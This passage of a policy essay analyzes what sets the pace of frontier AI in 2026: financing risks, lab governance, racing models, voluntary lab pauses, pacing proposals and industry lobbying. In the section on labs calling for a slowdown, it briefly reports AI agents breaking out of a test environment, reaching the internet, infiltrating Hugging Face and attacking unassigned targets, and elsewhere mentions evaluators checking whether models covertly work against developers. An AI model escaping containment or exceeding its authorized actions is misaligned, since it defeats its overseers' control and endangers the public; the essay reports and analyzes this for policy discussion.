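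Lenders could also pull back before customers do. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). "Circular" refers to deals in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank was concerned that nobody can easily see who would bear the losses, so trouble at one company could make lenders wary of all of them.

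Some critics blame deregulation for unsustainable AI valuations. Amber Sinha argued in *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* (2025) that safety and governance rules would have restrained them. Sinha cited a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who pointed out that major deregulation came before the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and 1990s, and the crash of 2009. On this view, lighter rules encourage investors to expect too much, companies build more than they can sell, and the crash that follows leaves less money for AI than steadier growth would have.

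The history is a weak guide here because Barr's examples concerned finance, where deregulation can directly let banks take larger risks. Revoking a duty to report on training runs did not change lending standards. Sinha also relied on a study that found most companies were getting no return from AI, and suggested that the technology might have a natural ceiling. Both points look weaker now, given the growth in revenue and capabilities since. Promises of light regulation may still have raised investors' hopes, but nobody has separated their effect from that of better models and rising sales.

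Even so, a bust could change the timing of AGI far more than a modest boost to investment would. Suppose deregulation gives labs 10% more compute, which brings every milestone forward by 22 days. If a crash then cut the yearly growth of compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold for two years, labs would end up with a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had, delaying milestones by about ten months (ln(4)/ln(5) years). Deregulation would lose its expected speedup if it raised the chance of such a crash by just seven percentage points. These figures are illustrative and leave out software progress.

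The chips would also survive a crash, and the remaining labs could rent them cheaply, which would make up for some of the lost investment. The amount would depend on the hardware. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialized chips, which Broadcom helps produce, would be harder than Nvidia's to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them.

### Who gets to decide

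At several AI companies, shareholders lack the usual power to replace managers who spend too much or move too slowly. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can keep spending on AI when other investors object. Elon Musk has a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to register its shares, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty gives directors legal cover to put safety ahead of profit, but they still have to decide when to do so.

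The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven founders share control of Anthropic. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary vote. Each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing a say in that share. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the trust is less independent than its power to elect directors suggests. Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that it needs to concentrate control and capital to reduce the risks of AI.

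OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation. Since a reorganization in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has been able to appoint its board. Under an earlier form of nonprofit control, the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, after Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues and nearly all the staff threatened to follow him. The directors could legally remove him, but without him they couldn't keep the people and computing power they depended on.

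Anthropic's suppliers have few formal rights over the company but plenty of practical influence. Anthropic's contract with Amazon caps Amazon's stake at 12% and gives Amazon no votes, board seat or board observer. Google held about 14% in June 2026, with a cap of 15%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that customers of the three companies' cloud services supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of that year. All three companies can see Anthropic's prices and develop competing models. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic's warning that its business would suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access to compute.

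Broadcom is in an even stronger position because it designs the chips, leases them to Anthropic and may lend Anthropic the money to lease them. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due at once. Broadcom could then force a slowdown that neither the founders nor any regulator wanted.

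### One company's decision to wait

Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed the start of pre-training for a new frontier model by more than a month. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company first wanted to strengthen its protection against theft of model weights and trade secrets. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

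At its recent pace, the frontier advances 1.2 ECI points in a month. A month's delay is also about thirty times as long as the delay from a rule that takes up 1% of researchers' time. This comparison somewhat overstates the decision's effect, because other research at Anthropic could continue and rivals kept training their own models. The frontier as a whole was probably delayed by much less than a month. Better security also protects Anthropic's lead, so the choice was partly in its own interest. Still, the company made it while signing some of the largest computing contracts in history, and neither Amazon nor Google had voting shares they could use to oppose it.

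The few people who control a company can also remove a restraint as easily as they imposed it. In its February 2026 safety policy, Anthropic wrote of some measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The leaders who were willing to hold back one training run also gave themselves more freedom to keep going when other developers do. A law would have made either choice harder to reverse.

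### Fewer, larger labs

Concentration speeds up frontier development partly because a bigger company can pay for a bigger training run. If two equally large labs merged and pooled their chips, the combined lab would have twice the compute of either one, equal to about five months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate. It could also avoid duplicating experiments. Alphabet already has some of this advantage because it can fund Google DeepMind from its advertising business. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion from outside for its AI build-out.

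However, the merged lab would have one fewer rival and might be under less pressure to hurry. It could spend longer on testing, or hold back an expensive model while the old one still sold well. It might also drop research directions that one of the two labs would have pursued alone. The delays and lost research could outweigh the five months, especially if progress depends more on new ideas than on the size of a single training run.

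The three leading labs have grown large, but so far each still has at least two rivals close enough to take its customers. Suppliers have also financed companies that compete with their own AI divisions. Google stands to earn at least $121.3 billion by renting computing power to Anthropic, which will use some of it to train models that compete with Google's own.

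## Competition between labs and rules to slow it

A lab with close rivals has reason to hurry even when its leaders would rather slow down. The first company to reach a new level of capability keeps most of the benefit, in customers, staff and investment, but would bear only part of the harm from a serious accident, which would also hurt its rivals and the public. If competition makes labs move much faster than they would if they agreed on a pace together, it may affect the pace of frontier AI more than any rule the government has repealed.

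### Why a lab may go faster than it thinks wise

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early version of this argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

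The winner's caution depends on how far ahead it is and how much the teams mind losing to each other. In a model with two teams that know each other's capability, a team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, so e measures the enmity between them. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s, its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its expected score. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. It holds back only if that is at least as good, so the leader has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With e at 0.5, it accepts 40%.

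That model has no calendar, so it can't show how many months competition saves. The economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), built one that does. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Capability rises from F = 0 to F = 1 over the period, at the rate

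dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here K is a lab's total compute, x is the share it gives to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with the help of a model of capability F. The exponent ε sets how strongly research speed depends on compute. Gan assumes that K doubles every six months and that φ grows tenfold over the period. Gan also assumes that ε is one half, so a lab needs four times the research compute to double its speed.

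Adding up this progress gives the arrival date. If a lab with research share x₀ takes T₀ months, a lab with share x takes T months, where

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

and γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which doubles every 12 months. Gan's reference lab gives half its compute to research and takes 18 months, so e^(γT₀) is 2^1.5, or 2.83. Suppose the lab halves its research share to 25%. Subtracting 1 from 2.83, multiplying by √2 and adding 1 back gives 3.59. Research capacity takes 12 × log₂(3.59) months to grow that much, which is 22.1 months.

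Halving research compute therefore causes a delay of about four months. The earlier formula for lost compute would give six months, since compute doubles every six months. The delay is shorter here because the cut begins only when takeoff does and hasn't had its full effect by the time takeoff ends.

Gan then puts three such labs in competition. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three, so when a lab speeds up, its rivals bear two thirds of the loss it risks. Arriving early also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

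N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits (0.25%), κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of final value (0.5). For three labs this comes to 8.3% a month, measured in cumulative hazard, which for small values is close to the probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule for all three, one of them would win the prize whatever the pace, and nobody could ignore the others' losses. The hurdle would then be r alone.

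| Who sets the pace | Danger a month's delay must remove | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs whose speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one lab achieves far less. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, a head start becomes slightly less valuable to the other two, and they cut their shares from 50% to 35%. By the arrival formula, they still finish in about 20 months, a delay of two months, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

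The takeoff is also faster with more rivals, taking 27.7 months with two racing labs and 14.6 with four. A merger that reduced three labs to two could therefore slow the frontier by almost ten months, about twice the time the merged lab would gain by pooling two equal sets of chips.

Gan also found that labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately, because none of them could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

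### Where the 18 and 69 months come from

Gan took the 18 months as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not measure the effect of racing in real labs. Gan also assumed that racing labs give half their compute to research, and chose κ, the sensitivity to a head start, so that the model would produce that share. The model's match with this assumption is therefore not evidence that real labs respond to competition this strongly. Racing labs would take 29.4 months if κ were half as large and 14.6 months if it were twice as large.

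The 69-month takeoff depends on how dangerous the race is. The 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's calculation is another judgment by the AI Futures Project. If the chance were 25%, labs under a common rule would give 0.72% of their compute to research, and the arrival formula would give a takeoff of about 48 months. If safety research did nothing to reduce the danger, a slower takeoff would only expose people to it for longer, so the labs wouldn't slow down even under a common rule.

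Gan's model also omits revenue and investment. Its labs care about the final prize but get nothing for serving customers before then, and their compute keeps doubling however little they improve their models. If real labs gave less than 1% of their compute to research for years, investors might well stop paying for new chips, and takeoff would then take even longer than 69 months.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Any lab that gains from being first and ignores part of the harm will go faster than the labs would if they chose a pace together. How much faster is unknown, and Gan presents the numbers as an illustration.

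### The labs call for a slowdown

Lab employees describe the same pressure. According to AFP's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that AI agents had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement in frontier capabilities without stopping development. The signers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

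The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* credits this for the large number of signatures. According to a count thezvi quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

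Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an actual slowdown on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned to them, and Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about these dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

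Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that someone could check its promises.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same that day, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

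### "Go ahead"

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered the next day that the leaders needed nobody's permission to slow down. In a post that Townhall (2026) reproduced, he told Amodei and Altman, "You guys are the frontier," and said they could stop improving their unreleased models if those were frightening enough. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel, and of wanting evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. He also argued that a slowdown would be in their own interest, because they could face enormous product-liability claims and customers preferred models that behaved predictably.

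Sacks is right that labs don't need permission to slow down. No law requires a lab to start its next training run, and OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 without asking for it. But the duopoly Sacks describes leaves out Google, whose models have set five of Epoch AI's records. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and Google didn't, they could lose customers while the frontier kept advancing.

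Sacks also suggested that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence. Antitrust law might apply to such an agreement because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted a waiver for this reason. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges some joint research and standard-setting case by case, so an agreement on pace might be legal, but companies can't be sure in advance. Altman, however, says in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) that the labs need not wait for an exemption or a new law to start earning the public's confidence.

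If lawsuits already gave labs enough reason to be careful, the race would be less dangerous than Gan's model suggests. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so a court can't make it bear the full cost of a catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating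 ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and created no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord does not limit how fast a lab may go. In Gan's model, safety measures of this kind can speed up the race. If every lab had to give 25% of its compute to safety, the danger at any given pace would fall, and racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. By the arrival formula, takeoff would then last about 16 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to 54%. The exact figures are not very reliable, since 25% for safety and 75% for research would leave no compute for customers, but labs may well decide to go faster when they feel safer.

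Audits could also help with pacing by letting each lab check whether its rivals are keeping a promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models could work covertly against their developers. OpenAI gives each evaluator only the access its assessment requires, so thezvi concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. An evaluator with access only to selected models and records could miss a secret training run.

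### How long the labs actually waited

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei's essay. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller runs continued, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Meanwhile, Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

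OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a pause in training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because greater persistence had to be weighed against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all of the company's research. Epoch AI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

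Anthropic's delay is longer, at least six weeks. On November 30 Amodei announced that pre-training of its next model would start in January instead of November, or later if safety work wasn't satisfactory by then. This appears to be the delay of "more than a month" that Anthropic had disclosed to investors in October. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

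In Gan's model, arriving six weeks late would reduce a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31% in a race among three otherwise equal labs. This rough estimate depends on the fitted κ, and a real lab could lose more if customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds were also buying them that day.

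Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic also decides when the safety work is good enough. The critique accepts that the company moved something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but says outsiders can't tell how much.

Anthropic adopted a waiting period at the same time. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, except for safety and security research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated that if AI went out of control after six more generations of Claude, the rule would gain humanity 84 days (6 × 14). Häggström considers this absurdly little and argues that a company that thinks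 it might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

Even 84 days overstates the delay, because it assumes no progress during the wait. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model doubled the speed of research, they would still do as much in each two-week wait as the new model would let them do in one week. The total loss over six generations would then be 42 days. Häggström's conclusion that Anthropic should stop altogether is harder to settle with arithmetic. In Gan's model, a lab that nearly stops has little effect on the frontier but greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, removing about a quarter of the danger that a rule common to all labs would remove. Amodei answers that a stop would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic can still build it safely.

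The delays fit more than one account of why labs race. Lab leaders may care about more of the danger than Gan assumes, or they may have slowed because of security and liability problems that would have cost them money anyway. The delays may also have been short enough for the labs to tolerate. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards, which suggests that it won't readily accept a much longer pause alone.

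### Waiting before a new model does research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits would start as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During that period, no frontier lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

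The AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer lag in August. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues propose that labs wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

Both proposals restrict the help researchers get from AI, and figures from earlier sections allow a rough comparison. The frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point adds about 9% to research effort.

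| Wait before a model may do research | How far its capability trails the newest model | Research effort lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 0.5 points | 5% |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal) | 2.3 to 3.5 points | 18% to 26% |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 10.5 points | 60% |

The 9% estimate is weak, and the loss would be larger if models became more useful to researchers. Labs could still buy more chips and train larger models, so frontier development would slow less than research.

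Enforcement would be difficult because capability and safety research often look alike. For example, a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning can make the model both safer and more capable. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company decides which kind of research it is doing. A lab might also split one large advance into several small ones, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Evaluators would need to see how researchers use models day to day, which is more than OpenAI's evaluators can currently see.

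### Reserving compute for customers and safety

Lifland and colleagues would also limit what labs do with their chips. Under one option, at least 70% of compute would go to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check the allocation, but they wouldn't have to judge whether a safety project was really about safety, because the lab would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research. A simpler version, meant as a stopgap, would reserve all compute for customers and so pause frontier training.

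If 5% of compute went to capability research, Gan's arrival formula gives a takeoff of about 33 months instead of 18. That delay is far longer than any lab has accepted voluntarily. Cutting research to that share would also require a big change in how labs work, since Anthropic spent only about 27% of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Still, Anthropic could sell the capacity it no longer used for research if enough customers wanted it.

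A fixed share becomes less restrictive as the total grows. If a lab's chip stock grows fivefold each year, it will be ten times as large after about 17 months, and 5% of it will equal half the original stock. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure capabilities, perhaps with the ECI, and adjust the shares. Labs could also try to disguise research as customer use, for example by selling compute to a friendly company that trains models for them.

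It isn't clear whether the US government could impose such a rule now. Lifland and colleagues believe it could require pacing with little preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no existing law explicitly mentions compute allocation or caps on capability. The government would probably have to rely on the Defense Production Act or on emergency economic powers, which nobody has used to pace a technology.

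### Capping the risk itself

The rule Lifland and colleagues prefer would limit risk rather than chips or models. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government might cap it at, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Labs would have to wait until they had strong evidence of safety, and could then move quickly. They would also have a reason to choose a safer training method even if it used ten times as much compute.

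The limit is less strict than it sounds. If three labs each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be 42%. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, and assessors could disagree by a factor of ten. Lifland and colleagues admit that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse the discretion this uncertainty gives it.

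OpenAI's proposal of November 30 relies on measurements that are easier to make. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would agree on capability thresholds and have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is hard to fake on text a model has never seen, but reinforcement learning can make a model better at long tasks without improving its predictions much. A threshold based mostly on perplexity could miss that progress.

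Any limit also delays new medicines and economic growth. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would therefore apply a limit only if labs automated AI research in ways that posed severe risks. Labs that crossed that threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to customer services or safety work.

Most of these plans call for federal action. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would bar states from regulating AI development, which would rule out a state waiting period or compute floor. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Even the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to act first, calling on them in a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) to set up a mutual pacing agreement immediately.

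### Would China catch up?

Opponents of pacing expect China to keep developing AI while American labs wait. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions during the wait and can hold China back in other ways, above all by tightening controls on chips. A wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than the American lead, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. The wait would have to end, or China would have to accept something similar, before the lead ran out.

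Lifland and colleagues make a different argument for the nine-month lag, the compute floors and the risk cap, which is that Chinese labs would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. Chinese labs learn partly by training on the answers of American models, and they could steal American algorithms and model weights. The argument is plausible for a lab that is behind, but it weakens as that lab catches up. The compute floors also partly undermine it, because they would require American labs to publish the results of a quarter of their computing, which Chinese labs could read.

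Rules that cause longer delays therefore depend much more on China's cooperation. Compute floors that stretched takeoff from 18 to 33 months would add 15 months, more than the entire American lead over China. Lifland and colleagues would start with American rules and turn them into an international agreement as early as possible. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes how that might begin, with two to four weeks of emergency decisions in Washington followed by an interim deal that strictly limits large data centers, to gain about three months to negotiate a better one. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join. If he is right, a short waiting period could still work, but American labs could not keep to the compute floors for long without losing their lead.

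## How AI companies shape the rules

AI companies help determine whether Congress passes laws that would bind them, such as a waiting period or a compute limit. They hire lobbyists, fund election campaigns and talk to the president directly, and some of their former employees become government officials. They also know far more about their own models than any agency does. If they can use these advantages to remove rules or prevent new ones, some of the apparent effect of government policy is really due to company power.

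### Lobbying

Lobbyists meet lawmakers and officials, explain how a proposal would affect their clients and often suggest different wording. Companies must report their lobbying spending every quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September 2026, more than any other big technology company. The chip designer Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record high for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, puts the three companies' total higher, at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods.

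Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 and OpenAI about $3.8 million, based on adding their third-quarter spending to the first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Eleven large technology and AI companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million between January and June, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six of the companies early in the year, more than one for every two members of Congress.

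These are small sums for the companies. Anthropic spent about as much on lobbying in the third quarter as it earned in 16 minutes of sales, so it can afford to lobby on any rule that might delay it by even an hour.

Companies lobby for government help as well as for fewer rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that they were asking for state support as much as trying to deter regulation. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on topics including safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. That protection could also help labs slow down together.

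### Election money

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot give money to candidates. The table covers the two main networks' efforts to influence AI policy. The fundraising and donor figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which used federal election records. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

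| Network | What it wants | Raised | Main donors | Spent | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | $125 million | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman | At least $54 million | At least 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | $80 million | Anthropic, which gave half | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Andreessen and Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, each gave the super PAC Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). An affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that Meta had started two super PACs of its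 own, one of which promised "tens of millions" for state races.

Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the network mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Its most prominent target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. The network spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost the June primary. The victory cost the network a second planned donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees protested.

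The money didn't guarantee loyalty either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI rules. The group's greatest effect may have been on lawmakers it never opposed. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and election results don't record how many did.

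### Officials, phone calls and expertise

David Sacks was a technology investor before he became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to The Information, Trump signed the January 2025 order on AI and asked Sacks whether it would take the country to the forefront, and Sacks replied, "Absolutely." An official with this background already knows the industry's view without hearing it from lobbyists. The shared outlook can also last after the official leaves. Sacks stepped down in late March 2026 but could still reach the president by phone two months later.

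Some executives have the same access without holding office. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump repeatedly in 2025, and after months of lobbying, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. The president can also influence the company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned in November over a scandal and that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump pressed the directors to do so.

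AI companies also influence the rules, less visibly, through their expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the labs. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed giving CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A year of that funding would equal about three days of Anthropic's spending on computing for research and internal use in the first half of 2026. An agency with so much less money has to rely on the labs' own tests and staff to judge what a rule should require.

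The administration also considered letting the industry do more of its own regulation. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order to create a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models. Such a body would have the necessary expertise, but the companies it supervised could shape its standards.

### The moratorium on state laws

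The industry's biggest push for deregulation was for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Congress considered in 2025. The ban was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also supported it. Altman told senators that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Amodei publicly opposed the ban because Congress was offering no federal law to replace the state ones.

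Republicans attached the ban to a tax and spending bill that the Senate could pass with a simple majority. Senate rules exclude provisions that are mainly non-budgetary from such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, accepted that version, but legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, as Inside Privacy recounts.

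Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. Under their deal, the ban would have lasted five years and exempted some state laws. Blackburn backed out, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

The industry came closer to winning than the lopsided vote suggests. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz claimed the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was doomed. The companies had most of the Republican leadership on their side, but four Republican defections were enough to deny them the majority they needed.

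Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Obernolte and Trahan then proposed a narrower, three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws.

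### The order Trump did not sign

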